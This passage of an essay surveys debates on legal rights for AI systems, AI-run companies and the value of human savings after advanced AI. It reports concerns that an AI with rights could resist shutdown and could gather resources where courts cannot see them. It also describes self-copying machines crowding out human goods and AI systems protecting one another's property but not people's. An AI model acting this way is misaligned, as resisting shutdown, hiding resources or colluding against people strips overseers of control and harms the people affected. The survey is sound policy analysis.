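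Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, go much further and argue that personhood for today's leading AI systems would be both unjustified and disastrous. They discuss the loss of human control and machine-run companies, and their recommendations include control by natural persons. Others worry that an AI system with rights could resist being turned off. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that American law already balances one person's rights against another's safety. They think even an AI system with a right to go on existing could be subject to a switch that suspended it and saved its state, though permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

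Arbel and colleagues accept that successful A-corps would accumulate resources, but argue that an AI system without legal rights would also have reasons to gather them, and might do so where no court could see them. If it held them through an A-corp, governments could tax or confiscate them. Voters could keep agents out of critical industries or limit the size of their companies. Other A-corps that profited from a stable legal order would also have a reason to help stop one that attacked it.

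This last safeguard depends on the companies being independent. As Zucca points out, many AI entities may run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once. A thousand companies run by copies of one model might protect the legal order no better than a single company. Taxes and limits on size also need a government that wealthy companies cannot capture, so they are likely to work best if legislators introduce them before the companies become rich.

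### Human-held money after advanced AI

A related question is whether people's savings will remain useful. In a 2023 notice on its website, OpenAI advised investors to view their investment in the spirit of a donation. One reason it gave was that it would be hard to know what role money would play after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

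The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect wealth to matter more. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), they argue that capital, such as machines and buildings, has so far needed workers. An eleventh oven adds little to a bakery that has only ten bakers. The need for workers has limited the return on capital, and it has let workers share in growth because more ovens make bakers more valuable. If robots can do the baking, the owner can buy a robot with every oven, and the eleventh pair adds as much as the first. Income would then go mainly to owners of capital, and those who saved most would grow richer relative to everyone else.

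Suppose a family has $1 million, earns 10 per cent a year and spends a tenth of what it earns. After 50 years it would have about $74 million. A family that had lived entirely on wages would have nothing to invest when the wages stopped. Trammell and Patel conclude that to prevent extreme inequality, countries would have to tax capital heavily and coordinate those taxes so that owners could not avoid them by moving their capital abroad.

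The two views conflict less than they seem to, because money and capital differ. A bank deposit of $1 million is a claim to a fixed number of dollars, while shares in a robot factory are a claim to part of what it earns. Inflation could wipe out the value of the deposit while the shareholder stayed rich. Money might also matter less for getting food and clothes if machines made them almost free, but people might still need it to get a house by the sea.

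Trammell and Patel's conclusion depends on governments and courts continuing to enforce ownership. Shares are no better protected than bank deposits in this respect, since governments can freeze both, as they froze the Russian central bank's bonds. Property rights also may not be enough if owners lose control of what the machines produce. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If buyers cannot reliably tell good machines from ones that mainly copy themselves, the copiers take over, and the economy eventually produces only machines, leaving people nothing to consume.

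If AI systems came to run the police, the courts and the power stations, a shareholder could collect a dividend only if those systems still recognised the shareholder's claim. Systems that owned property would have a reason to keep property law in force. But they could agree to protect one another's property without protecting the property of people who had little to offer them in trade.
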